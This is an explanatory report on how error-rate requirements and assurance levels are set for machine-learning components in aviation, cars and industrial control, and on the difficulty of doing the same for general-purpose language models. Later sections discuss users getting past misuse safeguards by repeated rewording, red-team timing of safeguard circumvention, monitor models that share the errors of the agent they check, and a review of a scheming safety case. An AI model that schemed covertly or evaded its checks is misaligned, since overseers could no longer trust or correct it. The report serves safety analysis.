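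EASA says in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and subject to further investigation, and refers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

### Limits on criticality and redundancy

The learned component also gets an assurance level, and EASA limits how high that level can be. At first, EASA will accept only components that contain no items at level A or B. It cites its limited operational experience with its own guidance and the lack, as yet, of an agreed way to show compliance with some objectives at the highest levels. Ground-based air traffic systems use other scales, and EASA excludes their strictest levels too.

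Levels A and B normally apply where a failure would be catastrophic or hazardous, so a learned component is still eligible if the worst failure it can cause alone is major. This limit is restrictive. Cima and colleagues analysed a camera system for detecting other aircraft and rated its unannounced loss as hazardous when another aircraft poses a threat, so by default the system would need level B.

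Splitting the requirement only partly avoids the limit. Under ARP4754, two independent items at level C can replace one at level B where a failure would be hazardous. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component, so a developer cannot put two networks side by side and claim a lower level for each. Because the wording concerns items inside the component, it seems to allow pairing a learned component at level C with an independent conventional one, which is a more convincing kind of redundancy.

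EASA also wants applicants to confirm that redundancy brings the expected improvement, for example by checking that items which must be independent have uncorrelated errors. This is the right check, but it is very demanding. If two detectors each fail once in 10,000 inputs, the correlation between their errors must be at most 0.0001 for them to fail together no more than twice as often as independent detectors would. Confirming this would take as much testing as the complete system would. EASA doesn't state how small a correlation must be for errors to count as uncorrelated.

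The assessment continues after approval. Applicants have to decide in advance which data to record in service, and set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that their design assumptions still hold. EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with these data, which could reveal clusters or changes in conditions that the test set did not contain.

### Translating the aircraft's operating conditions

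EASA distinguishes the system's operating conditions from those of the learned component. If an input is outside the component's operational design domain but within the system's, other functions in the component must still deliver the intended behaviour. If it is outside the system's domain, the system cannot perform its function, and monitoring, alerts and procedures must keep the operation safe. Applicants therefore need to know exactly where both boundaries are.

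In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose a method for defining the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, and the operating conditions of both the system and the component. They note that EASA makes these definitions central to learning assurance but gives developers only limited guidance on getting from one to the next.

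The sign detector shows why the translation takes work. The system's conditions might specify daylight, a taxi speed of up to 30 knots and detection between 85 and 66 metres from the sign, but the network receives only pixels. Suppose the sign is 1 metre wide, and the camera's images are 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At those distances the sign is only about 20 to 25 pixels wide. With a 120-degree lens, it would be 7 to 8 pixels wide. The component's conditions must therefore include the size of the sign in the image, which an engineer thinking only about airports and weather could easily leave out. Even thousands of test images in which the sign appears larger would provide little evidence of performance at the required sizes. Changing the lens would also change the network's conditions, even if the aircraft's operations stayed the same.

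### The move towards European rules

EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and should maintain the current level of safety. It covers the same two AI levels as Issue 2.

The proposal keeps the cautious approach of the earlier guidance. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA says it will initially limit how critical AI systems may be. It also rules out learning during operation, so developers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process.

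The main change is that NPA 2025-07 sets general requirements for all of aviation. Issue 2 could build on established safety assessments for aircraft design and air traffic services, but EASA noted that fields such as maintenance, training and aerodromes had no guidance on an initial assessment. The new requirements include a risk assessment that covers both conventional failures and hazards specific to AI. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each field.

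The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter test. It told Halldale that systems whose processing people cannot understand or trace are unsuitable on board aircraft. Under that criterion, a low error rate would not be enough to make a large neural network acceptable. EASA requires explanations suited to the people who use the system, but does not require anyone to understand every weight.

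Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA would follow its first proposal for AI rules with a second in 2026. The consultation on the first closed in March, but by September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. The usual assumption that a pilot will notice an error is harder to rely on for these systems.

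In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements" used in conventional development. Decomposing a safety target into component requirements depends on that flow-down.

### The joint aviation standard

DO-178 lists what developers of conventional aircraft software must do to reach each assurance level. A joint committee of the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on such a list for machine learning since 2019. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

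The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

The 2025 draft covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, but only for models that do not change in use. For aircraft, it goes up to level C, as EASA's guidance does. For ground systems, it goes one level higher than EASA's guidance, so a supplier of air traffic software could follow the standard without EASA accepting the application.

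Some researchers are working on the excluded levels. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an American report, builds a safety argument for a learned system at the strictest level. It uses Overarching Properties, an approach that replaces a fixed list of development tasks with three claims: the developers defined the right behaviour, the system implements it correctly, and anything extra in the system is harmless. The runway system is a case study for the method. A regulator would still have to decide what evidence supports the third claim for a network with millions of weights.

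Military regulators can set their own requirements. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025) covers AI that could affect airworthiness, including in flight controls. It requires clear performance targets for AI components in their operating context, and evidence that gives a level of confidence matching the risk of failure. It also calls for the safety case to reflect the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify the risk.

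### Cars

A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria, and suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure for the vehicle as a whole. It leaves manufacturers to work out what this means for a camera or a neural network.

O'Brien (2025), a safety engineer at the certification company exida, explains that under ISO 26262 a higher Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) requires more stringent design and validation and a lower probability of hardware failure. At ASIL D, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Neither this target nor the ASIL itself limits how often a network may miss a pedestrian when the computer and the code are working as designed.

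ISO 21448 covers those errors and uses acceptance criteria instead of ASILs. Engineers consider whether a hazardous behaviour could cause harm that the people involved could not easily prevent. If so, they set an acceptance criterion for the harm and derive a tolerable rate for the behaviour. An annex calculates this rate by dividing the accepted rate of harm by the probabilities that link the behaviour to the harm, much as Yu and colleagues do.

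Suppose society accepts 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour from unnecessary emergency braking. If another car is following closely in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 20% of the collisions injure someone, then one unnecessary braking event in 1,000 leads to an injury. The car may therefore brake unnecessarily 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. The engineers also set a validation target for the amount of evidence they need, which here could be 300,000 hours of representative driving without such an event.

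This gives a number for the car's behaviour, which engineers still have to convert into a requirement for the learned component. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses that step. It covers three ways an AI component can contribute to a hazard: random hardware faults, systematic errors in development, and outputs that are not good enough even though nothing is broken.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers start with the safety requirements the vehicle's designers allocated to the AI system. They refine these into requirements for measurable properties, such as accuracy or robustness under stated conditions, and for the data and the architecture. After training and testing, they analyse the remaining errors. If the component can't meet a requirement, they may need more data, a different model, narrower operating conditions or a change elsewhere in the vehicle. They then have to explain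 in an assurance argument why the result is safe enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal error rate and no new integrity level for AI. This is sensible, because a miss rate that is dangerous in a car without radar can be acceptable in a car with it. But like AMLAS, it starts from requirements that have already been allocated, so it leaves the allocation, which is the hardest part, to the manufacturer.

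The document is also provisional. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a form ISO uses to publish before experts have reached the agreement needed for a full standard. ISO reviews a PAS after three years and must convert it to another kind of document or withdraw it within six.

### Industrial control

In industrial plants, engineers follow IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Engineers calculate these rates from random hardware failures. For software, the SIL determines which development techniques they should use. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above.

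ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, considers AI in safety functions more generally. One of the two criteria it uses to classify applications is how the system uses AI. A network might make decisions within the safety function, help diagnose faults there, or serve as a tool during development. It might also operate outside the safety function, with or without the ability to affect it.

The other question, how well existing methods can assure the technology, determines its class. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. In Class III, nobody yet knows which methods would provide enough assurance. A small model with a few well-understood inputs might be in Class I, while a large vision network is in Class II at best.

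If a neural network alone decides from camera images when to stop a factory robot so that it doesn't hit workers, the network is part of the safety function. Alternatively, the network could slow the robot when people approach, while a conventional laser scanner stops it if anyone comes within a metre. The SIL requirement then applies to the scanner, and the network only helps the robot work more efficiently. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes architectures like this, in which conventional parts supervise or limit an AI component. They are better suited to robots that can stop safely than to aircraft in flight.

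It would be feasible to show that the network meets the failure rate for SIL 1, the lowest level. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or around four months of continuous operation with 100 robots. For the upper end of SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same robots would need to run for almost three and a half years, with no retraining and no important changes to the factories. IEC 61508 already describes this kind of statistical evidence for existing software, so the idea would not be new to industrial safety engineers.

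A technical report can only inform and advise, so the same ISO and IEC experts have been drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It is meant for developers and certification companies to check products against.

### A number, a grade or both?

| | Aviation | Cars | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document on machine learning | EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
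| Number for the learned component's errors | Yes, if the safety assessment is quantitative | Yes where developers derive one, but no standard value | None specified |
| Development grade | Assurance level, at most C for now | ASIL for faults, none for insufficient performance | SIL for the safety function |
| Force of the document | Guidance ahead of formal rules | Provisional specification | Advice only |

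EASA is the clearest in asking for both a number and a grade, and this combination makes the most sense for a learned component. The number covers the errors that developers can observe. The grade covers how they chose the data and ran the tests, which determines whether the number is credible. However, the same mistake can undermine both. If the developers forget snow when they define the operating conditions, the training data, test data and measured error rate will all leave it out, and a reviewer who checks the work against those conditions may approve every step.

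Car manufacturers have more freedom. They can give a pedestrian detector a strict limit at short range and a loose one at long range, without fitting either to a fixed scale. But two manufacturers can then derive very different limits for the same function, and an assessor has no common figure to compare them with.

Industrial practice is the easiest to defend, because a conventional device can often meet the whole safety requirement. This is not possible when the function depends on recognising things that only a learned component can recognise. For example, a laser scanner can detect that something is within a metre of a robot, but it cannot distinguish a child beside the road from a bin, as a car would need to.

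## Can general-purpose AI models be given component requirements?

The developers of a pedestrian detector cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they know the detector has to find pedestrians. A language model, which produces text in response to text, has no such fixed task. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program or advise a patient. It can also take actions as part of an agent, a system that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a payment system over many steps.

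### Open tasks and hostile users

Without a fixed task, a general-purpose model has no operational design domain and no operational profile over which to average its errors. Errors are also harder to define. A summary of a contract can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important clause. Engineers can use a stop-sign detector's interface to list every kind of wrong output, but from a language model's interface they can infer only that the text may be wrong.

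*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a general-purpose model can do after training it, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the prompts, documents and tools around it. An error rate measured in one product is therefore weak evidence about another. A valve maker can publish a pressure range and a failure rate that apply to all the plants it supplies, but the provider of a language model has no single task for which to publish a rate. The provider may also update the model without giving any say to the product's owner, whose test results then describe a model that is no longer in use.

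Some users also look for failures on purpose. If a model's safeguards let through one harmful request in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting an answer, and can then publish the wording that worked. The operational profile shifts towards the failures, so the original average soon becomes a poor estimate of the failure rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a hypothetical developer who instead measures the effort needed to get around the safeguards. Members of a red team are paid to try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes.

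### A workflow of 100 steps

A company that builds one product on a language model can restore some of what is missing, because it chooses the task. Suppose that an agent processes insurance claims in 100 steps and must complete 99.9% of claims correctly. If any wrong step spoils the claim, nothing catches errors, and each step fails independently with probability p, then

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.999, so p ≤ 1 − 0.999^(1/100) ≈ 10⁻⁵.

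The agent is allowed one error in 100,000 steps. If it got 99% of steps right, it would complete only 37% of claims correctly, and even at 99.9% it would complete only about 90%.

Now suppose that a second model checks every step and catches 99% of the errors, and that the agent then repeats each of those steps correctly. Only one error in 100 remains, so the agent can be allowed to make an error in one step out of 1,000. If the agent instead passes the claim to a person whenever the check finds an error, it will leave about 9% of claims unfinished. That might satisfy a safety target, since the unfinished claims do no harm, but it misses the target for completed claims.

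The check makes the requirement 100 times looser only if the agent and the check do not fail for the same reasons. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns of common-mode failures among many model instances that share the same weights. Using a different model for the check may not help enough, because language models' errors correlate strongly. In the table, the check misses every shared error and catches 99% of the others.

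| Share of errors that the check shares | Errors that the check misses | Highest error rate allowed per step | Claims that go wrong at one error per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% |
| 10% | 11% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9% |

If the check shares 10% of the agent's errors, the requirement for each step becomes 11 times stricter. Making the check better at finding the other errors hardly helps, because even if it caught all of them, the agent would still be allowed no more than one error in 10,000 steps. An ordinary program that compares each payment with the policy limit would be more useful, because it is unlikely to misread the policy the way the agent does.

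Errors that cluster within one claim have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent misunderstands one claim in 1,000 from the start and gets all 100 steps wrong. Its average error rate per step is 10⁻³, but it meets the target without any check. Independent errors at the same average rate would spoil 9.5% of claims.

It is therefore better to test whole claims where possible, and here that requires no more testing. For 95% confidence, the agent must complete about 3,000 claims, or 300,000 steps, without an error. Testing the limit of 10⁻⁵ per step also takes about 300,000 steps. To show that the check catches 99% of errors, it must catch about 300 errors without missing any, and at one error per 1,000 steps, collecting that many also takes 300,000 steps. Developers could plant errors to save time, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

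### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The insurance example starts with a defined task and a target. Barrett and colleagues found neither in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks these abilities.

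Barrett and colleagues compared this with what engineers in other safety-critical industries would supply, and found four important gaps.

- **System definition.** Google DeepMind does not make clear whether its claim covers only the language model or also the tools, memory, monitors and people around it. The reviewers drew up their own model of the system, with 11 components, and concluded that the tests cover just one of them, the language model itself. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
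- **Risk target.** There is no numerical limit on the probability of severe harm, and no definition of severe harm in the safety case.
- **Criticality class.** Google DeepMind does not grade the system on a scale like ASIL, so nothing determines how rigorous the evidence should be. The reviewers considered severity, exposure and controllability, and judged that the system belongs in a high class.
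- **Link between tests and requirements.** Google DeepMind describes its tests in detail but does not connect them to safety requirements or to a required level of confidence.

Google DeepMind tests the language model alone because a model that lacks the abilities needed for scheming should be unable to scheme in any system that uses it. The reviewers find this reasoning understandable but insufficient, because the surrounding system can supply part of what the model lacks. For example, a model that knows little about its surroundings may learn about them from its instructions, stored memory or the files it can open.

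Barrett and colleagues quote another Google DeepMind paper, which leaves the exact threshold for severe harm open because society should decide it. That is a fair point about who has the authority to set a limit, but aircraft manufacturers can work to 10⁻⁹ because a regulator chose that number, and nobody has chosen one for scheming. Barrett and colleagues reply that, until society agrees on a threshold, the developer must at least state what scale of harm its claim covers. Their own review used more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

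The gaps depend on one another, because nobody can derive a requirement without a target, and a test without a requirement has no pass mark that means anything for safety. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind calls some of its own thresholds somewhat arbitrary. The SMIRK team had the same problem with its 93% accuracy requirement.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case supported a decision to deploy Gemini or was only research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They praise its clear structure and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. They want developers to supply a hazard log, numerical risk targets, a criticality class, a plan that matches each requirement to a test, and an estimate of the remaining risk. These additions would expose the missing steps but would not make the strictest targets testable, as the reviewers acknowledge.

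### Claims with stated limits

Lee and colleagues accept that engineers cannot trace everything a general-purpose model does back to a specification. They propose templates for safety cases in which each claim states the conditions under which it holds. For example, a developer might claim only that a model is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. These conditions give the product something like an operational design domain, even though the model has none.

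Other claims rely on limiting what the system can do. The developer can block access to the internet, allow only approved tools, or prevent the system from sending commands to machinery. Lee and colleagues distinguish these external controls from limits that are supposed to lie in the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. This distinction affects how requirements are allocated, because engineers can specify and verify a block on internet access as they would any ordinary software requirement, while a trained refusal is another behaviour of the model, and hostile users will try to get past it. The external controls are therefore the easiest part of the system to give firm requirements, although each one makes the product less useful.

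Where nobody can justify an absolute level of safety, a developer can claim that the system is no worse than something already in use. For example, the developer might claim, with 95% confidence, that the system misclassifies no more often than human staff. Such claims are practical, but they can let the accepted error rate rise over successive versions. If each new version may make up to 5% more errors than the last, ten updates can raise the error rate by 63% without any of them failing the comparison. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

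Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often lacked a clear threshold or any information about how safe the baseline was. Many safety cases also omitted how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was, and at most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring in use. The templates require authors to fill in these details and to name the changes that trigger a new assessment, such as a model update or access to a new tool, but they do not specify what the threshold should be.

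### Decomposing the path to harm

Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that neural networks do not divide into parts in this way. It keeps the general approach of probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a core meltdown, but breaks down the path from the model to the harm instead of the model itself.

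*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its environment allows it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and document their assumptions.

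Each band may cover a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues consider precise probabilities unjustified when there is little or no history of failures. Such wide bands reflect the limited evidence, but they also limit what assessors can calculate. If assessors multiply three probabilities, each known only to within a factor of ten, the result may be uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

Clymer and colleagues show how such a path could lead to a requirement on safeguards against misuse. Their hypothetical developer estimates how long novices would be willing to spend trying to cause a large-scale harm, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. The developer makes these estimates first without the AI assistant and then with it, adding the time the red team needed to get around the safeguards. The increase in risk with the assistant must stay below a threshold. If the assistant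 would save a novice ten weeks of work but getting around its safeguards takes 15, it offers little advantage. The developer can therefore state the requirement in weeks of effort. The developer can measure the red team's time, but relies on experts to judge how long novices would persist.

### A risk model for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a calculation of this kind to nine types of cyberattack, multiplying four factors to get the expected damage per year. One model covers criminal groups that break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

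| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 (range 1 to 40), from industry reports and assumptions | Expert estimate |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500), from staffing estimates and past attacks | Expert estimate |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Past data and expert review | Expert estimate |
| Damage per successful attack | Past data and expert review | Expert estimate |
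| AI model's score on two hacking benchmarks | Not used | Measured |

Even the figures without AI are partly guesswork. To get ten groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 partners of ransomware suppliers, a total based on assumed numbers for each supplier. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked small companies. They used industry surveys for the share that both stole and encrypted data and the share that broke in through a software flaw. With the most likely values, the ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year. The total falls to 75 if the number of groups and the attempts per group are both at the bottom of their ranges, and rises to 20,000 if both are at the top.

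The benchmark scores are the only measurements of the AI itself. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how an AI that could solve a given benchmark task would change each factor. A single attack type required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight attack types, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts and one human expert review the results.

Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would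 hinder attackers, and partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

In principle, a regulator could run the calculation backwards, starting from a limit on yearly damage and working out the highest benchmark score that a freely available model may have. That score would be a component requirement in the sense used for sensors and detectors. But if two ways of consulting experts give damage estimates for the same score that differ by a factor of ten, the score limits derived from them will also differ widely.

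### Are doubtful numbers better than none?

Jackson and colleagues, some of whom worked on these risk models, report objections raised at a workshop with 22 experts. A detailed model with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Nobody can check the predictions against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Most current models also treat their factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because a language model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others.

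For attacks, assuming that the steps are independent makes the risk look too low. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when the same skill decides all five. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded. This works only if the experts can judge how much success at one step should raise their estimate for the next.

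One argument for using numbers is that the rules developers write without them can be vague. Many companies promise stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, but Jackson and colleagues note that such phrases are too vague to enforce consistently. A company that releases a model under such a rule has accepted some risk, but outsiders cannot tell how much or compare it with the risk another company has accepted. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who doubts that there are ten ransomware groups can find the assumption that produced the number and replace it.

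This argument supports publishing the estimates more strongly than it supports using them to show that a target has been met. The same safeguard may reduce damage most in two risk models whose estimates of the total differ greatly, and a developer can act on that. But checking whether a threshold has been met requires an accurate total. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm can happen. If the estimates for the modelled scenarios are sound and add up to more than the threshold, the developer has reason not to release the system. If they add up to less, unmodelled scenarios could still put the total above it.
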